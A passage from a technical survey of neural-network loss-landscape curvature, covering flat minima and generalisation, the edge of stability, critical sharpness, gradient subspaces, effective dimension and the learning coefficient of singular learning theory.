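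Opazo repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with five pairs of networks. Those trained with the reward were 10.6 percentage points less accurate on average, and they gained 11.9 points after he removed it and changed the optimiser settings. But the reward did not consistently delay generalisation after memorisation. Three of the networks memorised the training set without falling ten points behind on test images, and the other two fell that far behind without memorising it. On modular addition, none of the runs he could observe to the end showed the 3,000-step delay he had set as the criterion. In a separate test, he kept the proxy about 100 times higher by changing only a part of the weights that does not affect predictions, and grokking began at exactly the same step in all five pairs.

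Han and colleagues also acknowledge that penalising flatness hurts, but encouraging it beyond what ordinary training achieves helps little. They take this as a sign that SGD already finds flat enough solutions, though rewarding flatness may instead interfere with learning. The causal claim remains unproven because no experiment has changed sharpness while keeping confidence and the rest of training fixed.

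### Flat minima that fail

The proven guarantees that flat minima generalise all require another condition, such as small weights or representative training examples. Without such conditions, even the flattest minimum can generalise poorly.

In 2023, Wen and colleagues showed that the outcome can depend on the architecture and the data, using the trace to measure sharpness in two-layer ReLU networks. A small construction shows how the flattest solutions can fail. Let each input be a list of d values, all 1 or −1, with a label of 1 or −1, and use squared error. The network has one hidden layer whose units have biases. If it fits every training example exactly, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient. A hidden unit with activation h and output weight a contributes

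h² + a²(d + 1) ≥ 2√(d + 1) · |a|h

The products |a|h must add up to at least 1 for each example, because the output must be 1 or −1. The trace is therefore at least 2√(d + 1).

A network that only memorises can reach this minimum. Each training example has its own hidden unit, with incoming weights that match the example and a bias that switches the unit off if even one input value changes. Balancing the incoming and outgoing weights makes the two sides of the inequality equal. With d = 20 and 1,000 training examples, the trace is 9.2, the lowest possible, but the output is zero for all the other 1,047,576 inputs.

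This construction fails without biases, because each unit is then active for exactly one of x and −x (unless its input is zero). Each unit therefore responds to about half of all inputs and usually cannot be reserved for one example. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest networks without biases do generalise when the label is the product of two of the input values and there are enough examples. They also found cases in which SAM generalised well in experiments although some of the flattest minima did not, so SAM's success need not come from flatness alone.

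Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, found similar failures in convex problems, where every minimum is a global minimum. Each of their n training examples is a random list z of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, and the loss for weights w and one extra weight w₀ is

½ max(√(Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + w₀²) − ρ, 0)²

There is about a 63% chance that at least one position is zero in every training example. Setting the weight for that position to 1 and all the others to 0 gives a training loss of zero, which stays at zero for any step of length up to ρ. But half of all new examples have a one in that position, so the expected loss on new data is (1 − ρ)²/4, or about 0.20 for ρ = 0.1. Setting w₀ = ρ and every other weight to 0 gives zero loss on all data, but this minimum is sharp because the loss rises as soon as w₀ increases.

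Algorithms designed to find flat minima can also generalise badly. Schliserman and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss can reach a flat minimum that generalises badly, in a class of problems where ordinary gradient descent generalises well. SAM, which only approximates the worst step, can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and it can also generalise badly.

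These are worst-case results that depend on specially designed losses and on particular choices of step size and search radius. The number of weights they require grows exponentially with the number of examples, reaching about 10¹⁵ for 50 examples. The first construction also has a flat minimum that generalises well, with all weights at zero. It is still not known whether there are convex problems of this kind in which every flat minimum generalises badly.

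## What the top eigenvalue does and does not say about training

The top eigenvalue does not reliably predict performance on new data. Its use in optimisation is better founded, because it limits the learning rate at which gradient descent is stable. The learning rate also helps determine how large the top eigenvalue becomes. How fast the loss falls depends in large part on directions with far less curvature.

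### The limit on the learning rate

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic. If the weights are a distance e from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes that distance to

(1 − ηλ) e

The error shrinks when λ is between 0 and 2/η, because the factor is then between −1 and 1. If λ exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, so the weights jump across the minimum and land further away each time.

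*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quadratic with Hessian eigenvalues of 20 and 1. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. At a learning rate of 0.09, the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and both errors shrink. At 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89. After 20 steps, the error in the shallow direction has fallen to a tenth of its original size, but the error in the steep direction has grown 38-fold. On a quadratic with positive eigenvalues, the largest one therefore determines whether training converges at a given learning rate. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit on that eigenvalue from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9.

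Crossing the limit does not mean that the next step must raise the loss. Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, write the change in loss from one step, to second order, as

Σᵢ η cᵢ² (−1 + ½ηλᵢ)

where cᵢ is the gradient's component along eigenvector vᵢ. Only directions with λᵢ above 2/η contribute an increase. If the gradient has little component in those directions, the loss still falls, and the instability shows only after the oscillation has had time to grow.

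### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. In a small tanh network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, the top eigenvalue rose through almost all of training without reaching 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

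At a learning rate η of 0.01, the top eigenvalue reached the limit of 2/η = 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, more widely with each step, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training would have diverged on a quadratic, but here the loss kept falling unevenly while the top eigenvalue stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. Cohen and colleagues found this regime, called the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation, and in a transformer. The next few eigenvalues also rose until they levelled off near 2/η, so the top eigenvalue does not indicate how many directions are at the limit.

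The learning rate helps set the sharpness that researchers measure. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the top eigenvalue immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. They also trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10, following the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps, and the top eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,228. At a learning rate of 0.16, the stability limit, which is 2 divided by the learning rate, is only 12.5. Using a learning rate small enough to keep the eigenvalue below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at 0.16 took 329.

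Experiments by Cohen and colleagues undermine an old rule that sets the learning rate to 1/λ_max at each step. A fixed learning rate of one over the initial top eigenvalue did much better, even though it often raised the loss from one step to the next.

The pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the top eigenvalue usually drops near the end of training, because confident predictions shrink the Gauss–Newton term. Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With small random batches, the top eigenvalue need not settle at a predictable value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches tend to lower it. Ghorbani and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and batches of 128 images, which may be why they saw large eigenvalues shrink after they cut the learning rate.

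Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpening happens. Lowell and Kastner trained 368 six-layer fully connected networks with a solver that closely follows the path training would take with infinitely small steps, and split the top eigenvalue of G into factors. Alignment between layers mattered most. As training went on, the signals that one layer amplified most became the ones the next layer amplified most, so a small change near the input could produce a large change in the output. The alignment peaked higher with larger datasets. The word "caused" in their title is too strong, because they trace the growth mainly to one factor without explaining why training makes that factor grow.

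### How training survives beyond the limit

The two-weight model f = abx shows one way that oscillation can correct itself. With target 1 and squared error, a gradient step multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

Near the valley floor, ab is close to 1, so a² − b² hardly changes. When the weights swing widely across the valley, ab is far from 1 and the difference between a² and b² shrinks, which moves the weights towards the flatter part of the valley.

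With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the top eigenvalue is 20. Suppose training starts at a = 5 and b = 0.201, next to a minimum where the top eigenvalue is 25.04. At first, ab − 1 changes sign at each step and its size grows by about half, reaching about 4 before it starts to shrink. After about 25 steps, the weights are settling at a different minimum, where the top eigenvalue is about 12.8. The quadratic approximation does not capture this because it treats the curvature as fixed. Damian and colleagues described the general mechanism in 2023 and called it self-stabilisation.

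The example also differs from large networks in that its top eigenvalue ends far below the limit of 20. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often end with such a gap. They constructed a simple function on which gradient descent finishes just below 2/η, and proved why this happens from a large region of starting points.

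### Critical sharpness

Finding the top eigenvalue of a large language model takes many Hessian-vector products, and the fast attention software used in training often doesn't support the second derivatives that exact products need. Kalra and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring critical sharpness instead. They define it as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the optimiser's next update would raise the loss.

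The search for η_c doubles or halves a trial learning rate until the loss switches between falling and rising. It then bisects the interval between the last two rates until the ends differ by about 6%. If the search starts from the previous estimate, it needs only five or six forward passes, which evaluate the loss without computing a gradient.

The formula for the one-step change in loss shows what this measures. To second order, a step of gradient descent raises the loss once η exceeds 2/λ_dir, where

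λ_dir = Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ²

The curvature of the loss along the gradient is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. It is never higher than the top eigenvalue, and equals it if the gradient points along the top eigenvector.

The loss ½(1000x² + y²), which *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) uses for another purpose, describes a steep valley where the top Hessian eigenvalue is 1,000 everywhere. On the valley floor, at x = 0 and y = 0.5, the gradient points along the floor, and the curvature in that direction, λ_dir, is 1. If x increases to 0.01, the gradient becomes (10, 0.5) and λ_dir rises to 997.5. A sideways shift of 0.01 therefore raises critical sharpness almost a thousandfold, although the Hessian is the same at both points.

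The two measures can also change differently in practice. When Kalra and colleagues trained fully connected networks with full batches, the top eigenvalue rose steadily, but critical sharpness stayed nearly constant at first and then jumped to the limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start.

For Adam, stability depends on the Hessian rescaled to account for the way Adam divides each gradient component. With weight decay of strength γ, Kalra and colleagues derive the limit

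(2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β)

which for β = 0.9 is 19 times the first bracket. In transformers with about 100 million parameters, the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian fell during warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. It then stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the learning rate declined. Critical sharpness took a similar course, somewhat lower.

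In public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of training. It then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and through a further stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text. The edge of stability would predict a rise, because the learning rate declined over the same period.

The measurements cannot establish that the model was at the edge. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training, which changes the limit, and they had to rebuild Adam's running averages over 100 steps. A rise in critical sharpness could mean that the top eigenvalue grew or that the updates came to point more towards steep directions. The measurements are still useful evidence at a scale where few other curvature measurements exist.

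A variant of the method helps choose data for further training. Kalra and colleagues take an update computed on one mixture of text and find how far the model can move along it before its loss on another kind of text rises. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. The mixture that allowed the largest learning rate safe for every task was about 70% pretraining text. When they trained on a billion tokens, a mixture with 60% pretraining text and a learning rate of 0.00003 gave a good balance between mathematics and general knowledge. Staying within the safe range did not give the best scores on both tests, however, because scores on school mathematics problems were usually highest outside it.

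### Warmup, batch size and Muon

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* the opposite of progressive sharpening early in language-model training. In models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, the largest eigenvalues started high and then fell steeply. Their plots begin after the first update, when the top eigenvalue had already jumped from an extremely low value at the random starting weights. The steep fall fits the early drop in OLMo-2 and is compatible with later sharpening.

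They use the fall in curvature to explain warmup. When they shortened warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled near the end of warmup, and higher learning rates produced larger spikes. Across an eightfold range of peak learning rates, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak, but it stopped growing when they doubled the peak once more. The explanation is plausible, but warmup probably also causes some of the fall, because a rising learning rate lowers the stability limit and can force the curvature down. In addition, their plots show the ordinary Hessian, whereas their stability condition for an optimiser like Adam uses the rescaled one.

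Zhou and colleagues make the top eigenvalue central to their explanation of early training but barely use it to explain the later phase. Later in training, the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered most. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. Dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a different curve. To explain why larger batches reach a lower loss and smaller ones a wider basin, they derive a trade-off between the loss and the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. They illustrate width by moving the weights in a random direction, and the resulting change in loss mainly reflects the Hessian's trace.

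Muon, a recent optimiser, replaces each layer's momentum matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but nearly equal singular values. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived the corresponding rescaled Hessian and measured its top eigenvalue in a small tanh network trained on a subset of CIFAR-10. This eigenvalue stayed above the expected limit of 3.8/η, but training did not diverge. They suspect that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, and they leave the true limit as an open question.

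Another possible reason is that the limit of 2/η is derived for a rescaling that stays fixed from step to step, whereas Muon's rescaling changes with every gradient. For a single weight x, Muon without momentum moves x by η against the sign of the gradient. On the loss ½λx², x can alternate forever between 0.2η and −0.8η. The rescaled curvature is 1/|x|, so it alternates between 5/η and 1.25/η. Although 5/η is far above the limit, x does not diverge.

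### Equal top eigenvalues, unequal speeds

Ghorbani and colleagues' batch-normalisation experiment directly tests how much about training speed can be inferred from the top eigenvalue. When they normalised with whole-dataset statistics instead of batch statistics, training was much slower but the top eigenvalue was about the same.

The paper mentions only in its appendix that the whole-dataset version needed a learning rate 100 times smaller, which must account for some of the slowdown. The top eigenvalue is still a poor guide, because if it determined the usable learning rate, two networks with equal top eigenvalues should have tolerated similar rates.

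Ghorbani and colleagues attribute slow training to a top eigenvalue that is much larger than the rest. The steepest direction limits the learning rate for every direction, so the error along a direction whose eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller shrinks by only about 0.1% per step. This matters when the shallow directions contribute substantially to the loss. In the ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, those directions accounted for almost half of the total curvature.

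The top eigenvalue does not determine how long training takes. In the made-up spectrum, ten eigenvalues are 100 and the other 999,990 are 0.001. Suppose the weights start equally far from the minimum along every eigenvector, and the learning rate is 0.01. The first step removes the error in the ten steep directions, which halves the loss. Halving it again takes about 35,000 steps. If all million eigenvalues were 100, the top eigenvalue would be the same, but training would finish in one step.

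### A gradient concentrated in a few directions

For most of training, the gradient lies mainly in the directions of high curvature. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that falls in the dominant subspace, the span of the Hessian's top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. In three image classifiers trained with small batches, including a ResNet-18, this fraction started low and soon rose close to 1.

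A quicker test was the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. A random vector within the dominant subspace would give about 0.87, and a random vector in the full parameter space would give almost zero. Across changes of optimiser, batch size, architecture and task, the average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99. Even networks trained on random labels reached 0.86.

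After about 100 steps, the top ten eigenvectors continued to span much the same space, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed much faster.

Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that learning may happen almost entirely in the dominant subspace. To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² lies in a few directions, a step confined to those directions should lower the loss by nearly as much. This is exactly true in an example they gave, a linear classifier for two classes in which all examples of a class are identical. Moving in any direction outside the dominant subspace then leaves the loss unchanged.

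### Training without the dominant directions

Song and colleagues tested the argument on small networks. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent until the gradient was well aligned with the dominant subspace, then continued in one of two ways. One run kept only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace, and the other kept only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

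The loss stopped falling with dominant-only steps and eventually crept upwards. Bulk-only steps trained the networks as well as full steps did, even though the dominant part they left out made up about 90% or more of the gradient's squared length at the switch. This held for a fully connected network on digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a transformer on film-review sentences. The convolutional network was only about 53% accurate on its training data at the switch, so the result is not limited to the end of training.

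The steep valley shows how both findings can be true. Song and colleagues add noise by choosing randomly between two losses at each step, ½(1000x² + y²) + 100xy and ½(1000x² + y²) − 100xy, which average to the original valley's loss. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and y = 0.5, the noise pushes x by 0.005 in either direction at each step, and the steep walls pull it back toward zero by a tenth of its value, so x fluctuates around zero by about 0.011.

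At x = 0.01, more than 99% of the gradient's squared length points across the valley. An exact step in that direction would lower the loss by 0.0095, while one along the floor would lower it by only 0.000025. So Gur-Ari and colleagues were right about a single step. But later noise pushes x away from the floor again, so the gain across the valley does not accumulate. If y stays at 0.5, the fluctuations in x keep adding about 0.07 to the loss on average, however long training continues. Lasting progress comes from movement along the floor, where y shrinks by an average of 0.01% per step.

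In this model, bulk-only steps would leave x at 0.01 forever, so the loss could never fall below 0.05. This evidently doesn't happen in real networks, perhaps because their steep directions change as the weights move.

Song and colleagues have good evidence that noise causes the alignment with the dominant subspace. When they switched from small batches to the full dataset, the alignment vanished almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. Adding artificial noise or using smaller batches increased it. Ghorbani and colleagues had already proved a similar result for a quadratic loss with noise in the position of the minimum. They showed that if the noise is equal in all directions, the mean squared update along an eigenvector is, in the long run, roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue.

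At the edge of stability, oscillation moves the weights up the valley walls even without noise. In full-batch training at a high learning rate, the alignment jumped to nearly 1 when the top eigenvalue reached 2/η. Critical sharpness depends on the same alignment, which probably explains why it jumps to the limit in full-batch training. Dominant-only steps failed here too, and bulk-only steps again worked as well as full steps.

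Momentum and Adam align less with the dominant subspace, which Song and colleagues suggest helps make them fast. Song and colleagues split each step into its dominant and bulk parts and calculated an effective learning rate for each, which is the rate plain gradient descent would need to make the same progress against the gradient. The table gives averages over the transformer's first 1,000 steps, with learning rates of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

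| Optimiser | Effective rate, dominant part | Effective rate, bulk part |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Training was faster where the bulk rate was higher. The figures for momentum are close to what a simple calculation gives. With β = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient that keeps its direction accumulates to ten times its size, so its effective rate is 0.1. A gradient that reverses at every step partly cancels itself, so its effective rate is about 0.005.

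Two later papers support the main result. *BSFA* (2025) reports that rescaling the dominant part of each step barely affects training speed, while rescaling the bulk part affects it strongly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeats the projection test with several machines that train separate copies of a network and periodically average them. Dominant-only updates stalled or diverged, while bulk-only updates matched ordinary training or did slightly better.

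### What the dominant directions contribute

Optimisers should not necessarily discard the dominant part of each step. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, switched a network to bulk-only steps, which omit that part, after 6,000 ordinary steps and raised the learning rate. The loss at first fell faster than with full steps at the same rate, but training later became unstable.

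The top eigenvalue explains the failure. It rose and then levelled off under ordinary training, but with bulk-only steps it kept rising, as did many of the eigenvalues below it and the gradient. Song and colleagues had also found that bulk-only steps raise sharpness faster and dominant-only steps lower it. This fits self-stabilisation, in which oscillation across the valley moves the weights to flatter places. A run that never steps across the valley loses this limit on sharpness.

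Bulk-only training from the start was not clearly better than ordinary training either. Zakarin and Singh tried 12 versions of it on a fully connected network, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a learning rate of 0.01. All 12 had slightly lower test accuracy than ordinary training (37.6% to 39.6%, against 39.7%). At higher learning rates, several runs diverged.

The dominant directions also matter for learning very early in training. When Zakarin and Singh switched a digit classifier to dominant-only steps at step 30, its loss kept falling until about step 50, and bulk-only steps reduced the loss more slowly during that period. The period is short, but it is an exception to the claim that all learning happens in the bulk.

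They then gave the two parts separate learning rates. Putting more weight on the bulk part lowered the training loss, but test accuracy was best with relatively more weight on the dominant part. These experiments used small networks and 5,000 images, so the results need confirmation, especially the effect on test accuracy.

It is also unclear how the division between the dominant subspace and the bulk carries over to language models. Song and colleagues trained a transformer with two classes, so its dominant subspace had two dimensions. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, the head of the spectrum had about 8,192 eigenvalues, with no clear gap below them. Recomputing that many eigenvectors at every step is impractical, and a smaller subspace would leave thousands of fairly steep directions counted as bulk.

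## Measures that use the whole spectrum or go beyond the Hessian

Critics of using a single curvature number have proposed two kinds of alternative. Some still use the Hessian but include more of its eigenvalues. Others argue that second derivatives are the wrong tool at degenerate minima, and measure how much the parameters can vary before the loss rises noticeably. Both approaches still reduce each network to one number, so their usefulness depends on what information that number includes that the top eigenvalue leaves out.

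### Counting the directions that the data determine

The effective dimension of a Hessian with eigenvalues λᵢ is

N_eff(z) = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds about 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. David MacKay used this formula in 1992 to estimate how many parameters of a neural network the data had determined. In his Bayesian setting, z expresses how tightly the prior (the distribution of weights assumed before seeing any data) already constrains each weight. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trace the idea back to work on curve fitting in 1979 and apply it to modern networks.

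For the two made-up million-parameter spectra with nearly equal traces, the effective dimension depends heavily on z:

| z | Ten eigenvalues of 100, the rest 0.001 | Every eigenvalue 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90,918 | 166,667 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,996 |
| 100 | 15 | 20 |

At z = 1, the ten outliers contribute 9.9 of the effective dimension of 1,009. The rest comes from bulk eigenvalues that add about 0.001 each. At z = 100, the outliers contribute a third. For very large z, the effective dimension approaches the trace divided by z, and for very small z it approaches the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The uniform spectrum has the higher value at every z in the table because λ/(λ + z) levels off as λ grows, so curvature adds less to the effective dimension when it is concentrated in a few directions.

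The Bayesian theory suggests an inconveniently small value for z. It sums the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so with 50,000 examples and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the equivalent z for the averaged loss is 0.00002. At that value, both spectra have an effective dimension above 980,000, so nearly every parameter counts as determined.

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-100. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, their effective dimension closely followed the test loss, even though the number of parameters kept rising. Lower effective dimension was also associated with lower test loss among convolutional networks of various widths and depths with near-zero training loss. Wider networks may also be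 more confident, which could partly explain these results.

These results also provide little information about the bulk. Maddox and colleagues computed only the 100 largest eigenvalues of each ResNet, on the grounds that the others contribute little. At z = 1, that shortcut would give 10 instead of 1,009 for the anisotropic example, and 69 instead of about 920 for a million eigenvalues that follow the smooth rule λᵢ = 100/i. With 100 classes, the calculation probably covered little more than the outliers.

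A smaller experiment supports the idea that directions with low curvature hold little information. In a classifier with 2,181 parameters, Maddox and colleagues moved the weights a distance of about 10 within the 500 flattest directions, and every training point kept its predicted class. A step of 0.1 within the three directions of highest curvature changed the decision boundary substantially.

Effective dimension can change under reparametrisation, as Maddox and colleagues acknowledge, but each eigenvalue can add at most 1 to it. When the weights in the two-weight model change from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1, the top eigenvalue rises fiftyfold, while the effective dimension at z = 1 rises only from 0.67 to 0.99.

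### Basin volume

Another way to use every eigenvalue is to estimate the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss rises by less than a tolerance T. If the loss is quadratic, this region is an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to 1/√(det H), like that of the box in the description-length argument, and is infinite if any eigenvalue is zero.

*Hessian and Basin volume*, a forum post, proposes counting only volume that training could plausibly reach, by weighting it with the distribution of starting weights. In practice this means adding a constant to every eigenvalue. A simple version uses a Gaussian with variance σ² centred on the minimum and gives the basin a soft edge. The basin's share of the Gaussian is then

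Πᵢ √(c / (λᵢ + c)), where c = T/σ²

A zero eigenvalue contributes a factor of 1, so the product stays finite.

With c = 1, the basin of the anisotropic spectrum is about 10^207 times larger than that of the uniform one. Their traces are almost identical, which illustrates why the post calls the trace "simply the wrong measure" of volume. The ratio also depends heavily on c, rising to about 10^150,490 as c approaches zero. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate the product only if c is well above the resolution of the measured spectrum.

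Effective dimension describes how fast this volume grows as the tolerated loss increases. Near a given c, which is proportional to the tolerance, the share is roughly proportional to c raised to the power N_eff(c)/2.

A commenter on the post suggested leaving out the zero eigenvalues and multiplying the rest. One reply was that this amounts to replacing an infinite width with a width of 1, which makes the answer depend on the units. Another was that in networks with many spare parameters, the minima may form one connected set, leaving no separate basins to measure. The proposal in that reply was to use the Hessian for the valley's cross-section and separately measure how far one can move along the valley floor before the network's behaviour on validation data changes.

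*Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, another forum post, objects to the whole approach, arguing that the informative part of the Hessian is J, the table of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and that one should study J directly. This argument has some merit. At an exact fit with squared error, H = JᵀJ/N has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JJᵀ/N, a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. The eigenvectors of JJᵀ therefore show which examples the network treats alike, information that the eigenvalues don't contain.

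### The slope and evenness of the spectrum

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, summarise the spectrum by how fast it decays. They fit power laws to the Hessian eigenvalues of image and language models, and report that the fit predicts a language model's generalisation during training. They found conventional sharpness measures, which often work for convolutional networks, "nearly useless" for predicting generalisation in language models. In ByteDance's version of the abstract, they write more cautiously that the power-law prediction often works "in some occasions".

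The slope of a power-law spectrum provides information that the top eigenvalue does not. If two networks with a million parameters both have a top eigenvalue of 100, but the i-th eigenvalue falls as 1/i in one and as 1/i^1.2 in the other, their effective dimensions at z = 1 are about 920 and 210.

The result can be reconciled with the measurements of Meterez and colleagues if the two concern different parts of the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues found exponents that hardly changed between the middle and end of training, and an exponent that stays fixed cannot predict improvement. They fitted the tail of the spectrum, beyond about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), a forerunner of the paper by Tang and colleagues, fitted only about the 1,000 largest eigenvalues. In a language model, these would all lie in the head, which can change while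 the tail does not.

A single slope may also mix different types of layer. In *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Calvo (2026) finds that a related exponent, which links the Hessian's eigenvalues to the singular values of the gradient, varies systematically with layer type. Predicting generalisation during a single training run is also a fairly easy test, because many quantities change steadily as the model improves. Correctly predicting which of several finished models generalises best would be stronger evidence.

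Rényi sharpness, the measure of unevenness for which Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation with generalisation, ignores the overall size of the eigenvalues. It divides each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results pᵢ add up to 1, and computes the Rényi entropy

log(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

where the order α is positive and not equal to 1. The sharpness is minus this entropy. The exponential of the entropy acts as a count of equally large eigenvalues, and for the uniform spectrum it is exactly one million. For the anisotropic one it is about 503,000 at α = 0.5, but only 79 at α = 1.5, because higher orders give more weight to the outliers.

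The anisotropic network therefore has the higher Rényi sharpness but the lower effective dimension, although lower values of both are supposed to indicate better generalisation. The two measures rank the spectra in opposite orders, so using the whole spectrum does not settle which of its features matter.

Dividing by the trace removes the effect of rescaling a layer, which multiplies all the eigenvalues of that layer's Hessian by the same factor. It would also remove the effect of a rise in confidence that shrank all the eigenvalues equally. However, a layer with every eigenvalue at 100 then counts as no sharper than one with every eigenvalue at 0.002. The invariance to rescaling holds only within one layer, not for the Hessian of the whole network.

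The correlations are strong partly because Zhang and colleagues varied α and plotted the value that correlated best. They also give a rule for choosing α from the shape of the spectrum. They suggest 0.5 if the eigenvalues that matter form several clusters and 1.5 if they form one. The rule matched the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, but they checked it on the same experiments, so it still needs to be tested on new networks.

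Their generalisation bounds add little support for the measure. For a layer with a million weights, the entropy lies between 0 and 13.8. With 50,000 training examples and everything else fixed, going from the most uneven spectrum to the most even one lowers one of their bounds by at most 0.0083. Their training method improved accuracy over ordinary training, but it does not test the measure, because it replaces the Hessian with the squared entries of the average gradient. These are all zero at an exact minimum, whatever the curvature.

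### Minima that second derivatives cannot distinguish

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, distinguishes between directions with eigenvalue zero by how slowly the loss rises along them, if it rises at all. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's loss. Watanabe showed that for analytic losses, as ε approaches zero,

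V(ε) ≈ C ε^q (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent q, which most papers write as λ, is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

With one parameter w, the loss w² is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so its coefficient is the exponent, 1/2. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero Hessian at w = 0, but their intervals have lengths 2ε^(1/4) and 2ε^(1/6), so their coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. Making ε a million times smaller shrinks the interval 1,000-fold for w², about 32-fold for w⁴ and 10-fold for w⁶. A parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes 0 to the coefficient.

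A reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* uses this family of losses to defend a refined version of the flat-minimum idea, in which a lower coefficient means a broader basin. It also mentions the loss w₁⁴w₂⁶, whose minima form two crossing valleys. This loss has a coefficient of 1/6, because the flatter factor determines the scaling. For the sum w₁⁴ + w₂⁶, the coefficients of the two terms add up to 5/12.

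In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define the coefficient for the neighbourhood of a particular minimum and prove that it stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of parameters. In the two-weight model it is 1/2 at every minimum, including a = 10 and b = 0.1. Like Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, it can be interpreted directly in bits, because describing the weights takes about q more bits each time an already small error is halved.

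The drawback of this invariance is that the coefficient discards all the anisotropy among positive eigenvalues. Each direction with positive curvature adds 1/2 to the coefficient, and the size of the curvature affects only the constant C. Both million-parameter spectra therefore have a coefficient of 500,000, the highest possible for that many parameters. The theory can still distinguish degenerate minima that have the same Hessian.

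The learning coefficient also changes abruptly. For the loss δw² + w⁴, it is 1/2 for any positive δ, even 10⁻³⁰, but 1/4 when δ is zero. Real networks have many directions that are nearly but not exactly flat. Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 classifier has 410,880 weights but only 384 exact continuous symmetries. If those were its only degenerate directions, its coefficient would be 205,248, barely below the maximum of 205,440. A useful description of such a network needs a finite tolerance, so that a small enough δ makes no difference.

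### The trade-off between loss and volume

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, which produces a probability distribution over weights, the posterior, instead of a single trained network. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. For n examples and a region around a minimum with training loss L,

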